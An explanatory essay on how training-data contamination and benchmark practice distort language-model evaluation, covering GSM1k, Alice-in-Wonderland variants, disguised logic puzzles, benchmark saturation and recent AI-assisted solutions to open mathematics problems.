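The case for practice is strong for MMLU. A model that can name the capital of Peru but hasn't learned to reply with a letter loses a mark for a reason unrelated to geography. Practice with the format removes this problem, so the score becomes a better measure of knowledge.

GSM8K is different because training on 600,000 maths problems may well teach a model some maths. If it did, the older models became more capable during the experiment, and the newer ones really had been better at school maths before it. The disappearance of the gap shows that ordinary practice could have produced the newer models' advantage, but that advantage may still have been real.

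Spiesberger and colleagues mention a more general defence, which is that developers can bring every common task into the training data. That may well make a model useful for those tasks, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the score as evidence about problems outside the training data.

Unequal practice distorts comparisons between models. Before the models were given equal practice, every model in the Pythia family scored no better than guessing, and Qwen 1.5 looked far superior. Afterwards, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 all did about equally well for their computing power. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the best score at each level of computing power, shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage.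 The organizers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and it became normal for everyone.

The same research group has since tried equal practice on a larger scale. Zhang (2026) reports that, across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.52 with ordinary testing, which means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. The rankings agreed much better after identical practice, and Zhang and colleagues found that essentially one number per model accounted for its scores. That number may mostly reflect a model's size. The group's leaderboard, LM-Harmony, ranks models by this method, on the reasoning that most people would prefer a strong student who came unprepared to a weaker one who had crammed. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains useful for judging a model as it is.

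### When practice questions include the test

Developers now routinely train models on practice questions, and test questions can leak in by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened to Soofi S, an open model from a German research consortium. Its training data included reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. The program that collected them looked for files labelled "train". GPQA's publishers had put all their test questions in a single file that had this label by default, so the program collected those too.

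The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose from 32.3% to 43.4% over the later part of training. The developers noticed nothing because the rise was gradual and other scores rose too (HumanEval by 18 points and the science and maths part of MMLU by 9). Outsiders found the questions in the published training data, and the consortium withdrew its GPQA scores in July 2026.

Nobody has retrained Soofi S without those questions, so the size of their effect is unknown. A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data, gives a rough idea. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium first reported a lead of 9.6 points over Nemotron on GPQA-Diamond. The lead was 1.1 points on the science and maths part of MMLU, and Soofi S was slightly behind on a harder version of MMLU.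 Most of the GPQA lead therefore probably came from the leak. This gives little reason to doubt the model's other scores, which The Decoder reports a consortium partner confirmed with unpublished questions.

Droste and colleagues now check each practice set against its original publication, which should prevent the same mistake. They also scan for runs of matching words, but that would miss most reworded questions like the ones that caused the problem here.

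### A method or a template

If a model solves an unseen item in a familiar format, that is good evidence that it didn't recall the answer, as long as no reworded copy of the item was in the training data. It is much weaker evidence that the model didn't copy a solution template, because benchmark makers usually build their items to one plan, and a template that fits the published items will usually fit the unseen ones too.

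Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 40% chance that a system relies on recall, a 40% chance that it copies a template and a 20% chance that it uses a general method. On an unseen item in the familiar format, a system that relies on recall would pass 10% of the time, and the other two kinds would pass 90% of the time. On an item that doesn't fit the template, a system that uses a general method would pass 90% of the time, and the other two kinds would pass 10% of the time.

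| | Recall | Template copying | General method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After three passes in the familiar format | under 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| After one more pass, on an item that doesn't fit the template | under 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The three passes nearly rule out recall, but template copying is still twice as probable as a general method, as it was before testing. A hundred more passes in the same format would not change that ratio.

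Evidence from other tests can change those odds. Olmo 3's gain on HumanEval after practice on MBPP suggests that it learned something fairly general about writing short programs. There is no such evidence for the murder mysteries in MuSR. A system that checks two suspects for means, motive and opportunity could solve all of them and still wrongly accuse a suspect in a story where the death was an accident.

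## New questions that need the same method

The most direct way to check an old score is to test the model on new questions that need the same method. A model that scored well by recalling answers should do worse on the new questions, because it has no answers to recall, while one that scored well through ability should do about as well as before.

Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share m of the old questions and works out the rest, getting a fraction a of them right. On the new questions it can only work things out, so it scores a. The difference between the two scores is:

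$$\text{drop} = \big(m + (1-m)\,a\big) - a = m\,(1-a)$$

If a model recalls 20% of the old answers and can solve half of such problems, its score drops by 10 points on new questions. If it can solve 95% of such problems, the drop is only 1 point, because it would have solved nearly all the recalled questions anyway. The drop therefore measures how much recall raised the score, which can be very little even if the model had seen the whole test.

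The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. If they are harder, even a model that recalled nothing will score lower, and if they are easier, they may hide a real drop. The examiner also needs many questions. If a model can solve 80% of such questions, its scores on two sets of 30 will typically differ by about 10 points by chance. With 1,200 questions in each set, chance will rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points.

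It is harder to be sure that the model hasn't seen the new questions. Anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to its developer's servers, and once the questions are published, they are new only to models trained before then.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and spent about $180,000 paying people to write, check and solve problems.

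Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Someone else then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw it out if the two answers differed. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. Because large numbers are harder for models, the team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

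People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models too old to have seen GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two sets, but GPT-2's result is weak evidence because it solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

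The table shows some of the results for models from 2024 and earlier. The last column applies the formula above, on the assumption that recall caused the whole drop and that models recalled easy and hard problems equally often.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Implied share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 12% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 29% |
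| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 20% |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | 0% |

Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less clearly. The largest drop was 8 points in the final version of Zhang and colleagues' paper. Some sources, including Scale AI's website, still give the 13 points reported in the first version.

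The drop for any one model depends on details of the test. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with different worked examples and a different answer format in the prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. A maths model from DeepSeek went from scoring 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K to scoring 6 points lower. The first prompt suited that model so badly that it scored 19% on GSM8K, compared with 76% with the second. A pattern across a family of models is therefore better evidence than one model's drop.

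### Why the leading models barely dropped

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small drops among the leading models. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones, or their developers may have been more careful to keep the test out of the training data. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone.

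The formula also supports this explanation, since a strong model gains little from recall. For the same reason, a strong model's result is weak evidence of what it had seen. The margin of error on GPT-4o's drop is about 2 points either way. A true drop of 2 points would mean that GPT-4o had recalled 28% of GSM8K, so the test can't rule out a good deal of memorization.

Models whose scores dropped could still solve new problems. Phi-2 solved half of the GSM1k problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2's new score was about nine-tenths of its original one, so its ability was real, though the original score was too high.

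To find out whether leaks had caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test. Models that gave the text a higher probability tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had memorized some of it, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The abstract labels this figure r², which would imply a stronger link, but the body of the paper gives it as the correlation itself.)

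Some models didn't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops in score but assigned the text of the test a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned the right chains of reasoning indirectly, from a second model that graded its steps during training. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, but their scores hardly dropped. Their developers had published the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, so a small leak had apparently not raised the scores. Developers can also raise a score without any leak by collecting similar problems as training data, or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

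Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so models trained since then may have been trained on it.

### The same problem with other numbers

An easier way to get new questions of equal difficulty is to keep one problem and change the numbers. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, did this with the "Alice in Wonderland" problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The numbers never go above 7, so the arithmetic is equally easy every time.

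Models answered four versions of the problem, at least 30 times each for every wording of the instructions. GPT-4 got one version right almost every time and another wrong almost every time. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models of the time scored below 40%, and many never gave a right answer.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. Nezhurina and colleagues also described the same families and asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models did well on these questions, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The number of girls is also M + 1, so the models could do the sum but had trouble working out that the original question called for it.

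An examiner who had used only one version could have reached almost any conclusion about GPT-4, depending on the version. Sixty right answers to the easy version would have seemed to show strong ability, and sixty wrong answers to the hard one would have seemed to show none. Asking one question many times measures how consistently a model answers it, but gives little evidence of how many other questions the model can answer. Even four versions are few, and Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of variety as a key limitation of their study.

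Reasoning models did better on average, but most models' scores still varied widely between versions. To reduce the risk that the models had seen the problem in training, Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on variants such as "AIW Friends", which replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares the results with scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems.

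| Model | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Six models with similar scores on hard mathematics ranged from 0.3% to 69.8% on a problem about friends. The 0.3% is odd, because a much smaller model that DeepSeek trained in the same way scored 10.7%. Consistently misreading the question might explain the low score better than weak reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, averaging over 70% on three variants with little variation, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether their training data included similar problems.

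The final version of the study came out in January 2026, but its newest models date from mid-2025, so these figures don't describe the models of late 2026. Newer models have solved at least one problem whose numbers had changed, the river crossing with a weight limit and a dove.

### Training on the template

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem became public. The model solved nearly every version of the problem, including one about Bob instead of Alice, but its accuracy dropped sharply on an unpublished variant with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect the original problem was in its training data.

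To see whether a leak could have this effect, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples generated from the original template. Before this training, the model had almost never solved the problem. Afterwards it solved most versions nearly every time and did well on the Bob version too, but it still did poorly on the unpublished variant, much like Claude.

The experiment shows that training on the template can produce Claude's pattern of results, but we don't know whether this happened to Claude, since a month is a short time for a new puzzle to reach a model's training data. Another possible explanation is that the variant with two named children is harder, although Nezhurina and colleagues designed it to be about as difficult as the original.

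### Famous puzzles in disguise

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, changed the words of two famous puzzles, the Zebra and Einstein puzzles, but kept their logic. In both, the solver uses clues to fill a five-by-five grid with one row for each category, such as pets or drinks. Beyer and Reed translated every clue into symbols, so that "the dog owner drinks coffee" became A = B, and then replaced the symbols with new words. Drinks might become hobbies. Someone who solves the puzzle by logic should find the new version about as hard as the old one.

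GPT-4o filled in the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. Its accuracy fell as Beyer and Reed replaced more categories, and was close to the 20% expected from guessing when they replaced all five. It did about as badly when they kept the categories but changed the items, for instance from yellow to azure.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, did well on the Einstein puzzle when up to two categories were replaced, and worse when more were. On partly changed puzzles, all its mistakes were in the rows with new words. This suggests recall, because the clues tie the rows together, and someone working the puzzle out would probably make mistakes in the original rows too.

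Beyer and Reed also generated 4,250 new grid puzzles. The open models they tested did about as well on the disguised famous puzzles as on new ones of the same size, so the disguise seems to have removed the advantage of familiarity without making the famous puzzles harder than unfamiliar ones. The best of these models, Llama 3.3 70B, got only 34% of the cells right on new five-by-five puzzles.

Wording can affect scores for reasons other than recall. Most models did better on a plain rephrasing of the Zebra puzzle than on the version from the web, the opposite of what recall would predict. Beyer and Reed suggest that the passive sentences in the original may have caused trouble. Disguising the puzzles also helped in Malek and colleagues' study of trivial puzzles, but the famous answer was wrong in that study, so a model gained by not recognizing the puzzle. A model that doesn't recognize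 the Einstein puzzle loses a shortcut, because the famous answer is right.

### Do private tests last longer?

If leaks were the main reason that scores rise, tests with secret questions should remain useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this effect in the Evaluating Evaluations Coalition's study of 60 benchmarks. They measured saturation by how hard it is to tell the five best models apart:

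$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the expected random error in the gap between them. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, which was true of 29 benchmarks.

That count depends on how they calculate the error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 92% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, S is 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. With all 1,000 questions, S would be 0.09, which counts as low. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changes, so comparisons between groups are more dependable than the count.

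Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. Suppose half of all public benchmarks are saturated but only a quarter of private ones. A sample of four private benchmarks would include at least two saturated ones about 26% of the time, so even a large benefit from secrecy could easily go unnoticed.

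The result is therefore only weak evidence against leaks as the main cause of rising scores. Saturation is also an indirect measure. The top models might score alike because they have mastered the task, memorized the test, or practised on similar questions, and such practice can happen without a leak.

A benchmark's number of questions and age predicted saturation most consistently. About 55% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two years old, although this difference alone was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed test, but they can't separate this from real progress with their data.

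### Rankings that hold while scores fall

Paul compared model rankings on original and reworded questions, using 264,761 rewordings. The two versions put more than 95% of pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's τ was above 0.9). But two models with perfect scores differed about fortyfold in how sensitive they were to rewording.

Scores were lower on newer benchmarks meant to replace older ones. In Paul's 2026 paper, the score fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, and the models ranked in the same order. The score fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player must discover. Later models may do much better.

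A fall of this kind is evidence of exposure only if the new test is as hard as the old one. Suppose solving one SWE-bench Pro task were as hard as solving four SWE-bench Verified tasks in a row. A model that solved 93.9% of the old tasks would then solve 0.939⁴, or 77.7%, of the new ones, almost exactly the reported figure, even if it had seen none of the tasks in advance. The fall on ARC-AGI-3 is even harder to interpret because playing an unfamiliar game takes skills that a static puzzle doesn't test.

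The old SWE-bench score itself is better evidence of exposure. OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, many of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. Some of those passes may have been luck, but prior knowledge of the solutions would explain them more easily.

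The pattern of drops across models can help show whether scores fell because the new test was harder or because the models had seen the old one. In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo reports that when Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019 for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the order of the models hardly changed. A similar fall for every model suggests that the new test was harder. On GSM1k, some models dropped by 6 to 8 points and others not at all, which a harder test does not easily explain.

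Even so, a stable ranking doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated. If every developer had trained on the same leaked questions, all the scores might be too high by a similar amount, and the order would stay the same. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* points out that a distortion that affects two training methods equally doesn't bias a comparison between them, but contamination can still bias a particular model's score.

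### What a small drop is worth

The score on the new questions matters more for judging ability than the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7 points from GSM8K to GSM1k while Claude 3 Sonnet's rose by nearly 2, yet Math-Shepherd solved slightly more of GSM1k (75.4% against 73.5%). The drop is a reason to distrust Math-Shepherd's GSM8K score, but not to think it is worse than Claude 3 Sonnet at such problems.

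A model with a high score and no drop on the new questions can solve new problems like the old ones. It may have gained that ability by practising on thousands of similar problems, and a test like GSM1k can't show whether the ability extends any further. GSM1k's problems imitate GSM8K's so well that people could barely tell the two sets apart. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that practice on similar problems raises both scores and leaves little or no drop, unless it follows the old questions so closely that it helps more with them.

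For example, an examiner who changed only the name from Alice to Bob would have found that the fine-tuned Llama model still did well. Only the variant with two named children showed how narrow that success was.

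## Problems that nobody had solved

Examiners can rarely be certain that a benchmark question wasn't in the training data. An open problem in mathematics is a safer test, because a solution that nobody has found can't be in that data. The data may still contain useful methods, partial results, or a complete solution that the people who call the problem open have overlooked.

### Ten Erdős problems with published solutions

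Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems from Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, said in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found solutions to the problems in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about. His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, as Futurism also reported.

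Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had regurgitated answers from the internet as its own. Bloom gave a more favorable account, saying that it had found references. Finding a paper that the site's owner had missed is useful, but it is evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than at solving problems. When judging problem-solving ability, it doesn't matter whether a model met the solution in training or looked it up during the test.

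Anyone who gives a model a long list of open problems risks the same mistake. Suppose 5% of the problems have an overlooked solution. If the model finds 80% of those solutions and solves 1% of the other problems, about 81% of its apparent successes will be old solutions.

A computer can check that a proof is valid, but people have to confirm that it answers the intended question and that nobody had answered it before. In November 2026, volunteers' AI agents reported 2,616 solutions within days on a website called Left to Solve. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, the site has separate categories for results that were already known and for solutions to wrongly stated problems.

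### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem that nobody had solved. The problem, from 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The best known arrangement was a rescaled square grid, which most mathematicians thought was close to the best possible.

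The model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, which means that each doubling of the number of points adds about 1% to the number of unit distances per point. In the grid, the gain from each doubling eventually shrinks towards zero.

OpenAI (2026) describes the method as an extension of Erdős's own. His grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, and it used tools familiar to number theorists to show that suitable systems exist. The relevance of these tools to a question about points in a plane was a surprise.

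The training data very probably contained the tools, but most opinion in it would have been that the conjecture was true, so a model that repeated what mathematicians usually said would have reached the wrong conclusion. Copying a template is also a poor explanation, because a proof holds only if every step fits.

It is also very unlikely that an existing solution had been overlooked. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, many papers on the problem had brought little improvement. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) presented a simplified proof that they had verified themselves. Bloom had corrected OpenAI seven months earlier.

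### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that, in that case, a single polynomial map would undo it everywhere.

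On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. It is a map in three dimensions whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

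The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them must cancel. But the map has at most 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of its three polynomials.

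Andrew Blumberg, another mathematician, was less impressed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes him as saying that there are many polynomials and that checking them all is hard for people but "not hard for machines". But no machine could have checked them all here. Even if each of the 360 coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to check, so the model must have narrowed the search somehow. Blumberg's better point is that someone can find a counterexample without being able to sustain a long proof.

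Recall is even less plausible here than for the unit distance problem. Anyone who had a counterexample could have convinced other mathematicians in minutes, so it is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This reply is only weak evidence that the answer was missing from the training data, because a model that had seen one obscure counterexample would still have read far more often that the problem was open.

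### What OpenAI could have seen before the Navier–Stokes proof

Exposure became a serious question with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that about 10,000 agents running on an internal model found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

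Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said they had proved blowup for several related sets of equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, again with a smooth outside force. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

Buckmaster says OpenAI had heard about his and Alpöge's progress before it started work. OpenAI agrees that it started on September 1 after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it later realized the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. A rumour can help a lab decide which problem is worth the computing time, but it doesn't provide a proof.

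The drafts are a more serious matter. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all of their drafts into Codex. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training. He accuses nobody and says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data.

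OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release. At first, it also said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, it said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training.

The question was reasonable because, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*, OpenAI trains on what people with individual accounts type into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. The second denial covers the most important period, because the pair completed their computer-checked Euler proof in August. But it doesn't cover their earlier drafts, from a project that had gone slowly for most of a year.

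Buckmaster also thought it suspicious that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. But OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force. The approach was also already public.

### Borrowing a method

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had introduced that approach in published work, and both AI-assisted teams relied on it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa construct an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a cascade that blows up. The force on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so their result didn't meet the conditions of the prize. Both teams worked out how to keep the combined force smooth. OpenAI's agents could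 also read a stored copy of the internet, so they didn't need to remember the published method from training.

Nobody disputes that this borrowing was possible, and such borrowing is normal in mathematics. After OpenAI released a large set of further proofs in October 2026, the mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two of the problems. Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the two problems could hardly be further apart, and he calls the solutions deeply creative. The model had learned or looked up the trick, but it still had to identify where it would help.

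If the private drafts had reached OpenAI's model, they would have supplied more than the published papers did, perhaps including the way to keep the force smooth. How much this would weaken the evidence depends on the ability in question. Suppose a system that can find the missing step itself has a 50% chance of proving the Navier–Stokes result, while a system that can only extend other people's ideas has a 40% chance if it has absorbed the drafts and a 0.1% chance if it hasn't. If there is a 5% chance that the drafts reached the model, the first system is about 24 times as likely as the second to produce the proof. If there is a 50% chance, it is only about 2.5 times as likely.

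A leak would matter much less for the more modest claim that the system can complete a very long argument correctly. The drafts could not have contained the finished proof, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version of the problem. OpenAI's agents also proved blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, whereas the pair's proof needed one.

### Successes and attempts

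In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. But we can't calculate a success rate from that count without knowing the number of attempts.

In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the money on without success. A system will have about ten solutions to announce whether it tries 20 such problems and solves half or tries 1,000 and solves 1%.

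In its October release, OpenAI published papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which would be about 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Success rates therefore vary too much for any one of them to describe a model's ability at open problems in general. A fixed list helps because nobody can choose the problems after seeing the results. By summer 2026, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems on one such list from the research group Epoch AI, according to Understanding AI.

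Reporting only the successes is less misleading for unsolved problems than for benchmark scores, where the best of many results may be luck. Nobody produces a valid hundred-page proof by luck, however many other problems they failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* therefore calls the successes an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Errors still get through when nobody has checked a proof by computer. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers in the October release, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof.

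A subtler worry is that the famous problems AI systems solved may have been ones that happened to suit them. Finding counterexamples is the most obvious kind of problem that might, but counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spaced. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that this result is different because people had named that problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of very powerful AI. This is a good answer to the objection that the problem was picked as evidence only after it was solved. But Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting before Claude outpaced him, so the proof is evidence of what the two of them can do together.

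### What a familiar puzzle can add

Anyone who knows about these proofs should start with a high prior, say 99%, that the systems behind them can solve ordinary logic puzzles. A pass on the farmer's river crossing raises that to 99.4%, using the earlier likelihood ratio of 1.8 for an even chance of a leak. Even a pass on a puzzle that was certainly not in the training data, with a ratio of 9, raises it only to 99.9%.

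Close relatives of these systems should also get a higher prior, though how much higher depends on how the parent system worked. The Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents and, by one OpenAI researcher's estimate, several million dollars of computing, so it is weak evidence about what a cheaper model can do in a single quick reply. The October results are more informative about ordinary use, because they took an average of about three hours of computing each, mostly from a single prompt. The model that produced the unit distance proof was also general-purpose, so related models are more likely to share the ability. These results raise the prior much less for a small model from another developer, and an examiner would still learn a good deal if that model passed a clean test.

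The evidence is also stronger for some kinds of reasoning than for others. In spring 2026, Bloom told Physics World that AI did much better in some areas of mathematics than in others, and that he knew of nothing interesting it had done in category theory, a very abstract field. The October results covered most broad areas of mathematics, so that gap has probably narrowed. Outside mathematics, a model often has no equivalent of a proof checker to detect wrong steps, for instance when working out what a character in a story knows.

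A system that can prove a theorem over several hours may also answer a riddle carelessly in a few seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, got most of the altered riddles wrong when it answered without extended reasoning. It is therefore still worth giving altered riddles to the systems that produced the proofs, to test how carefully they read a question that looks familiar.
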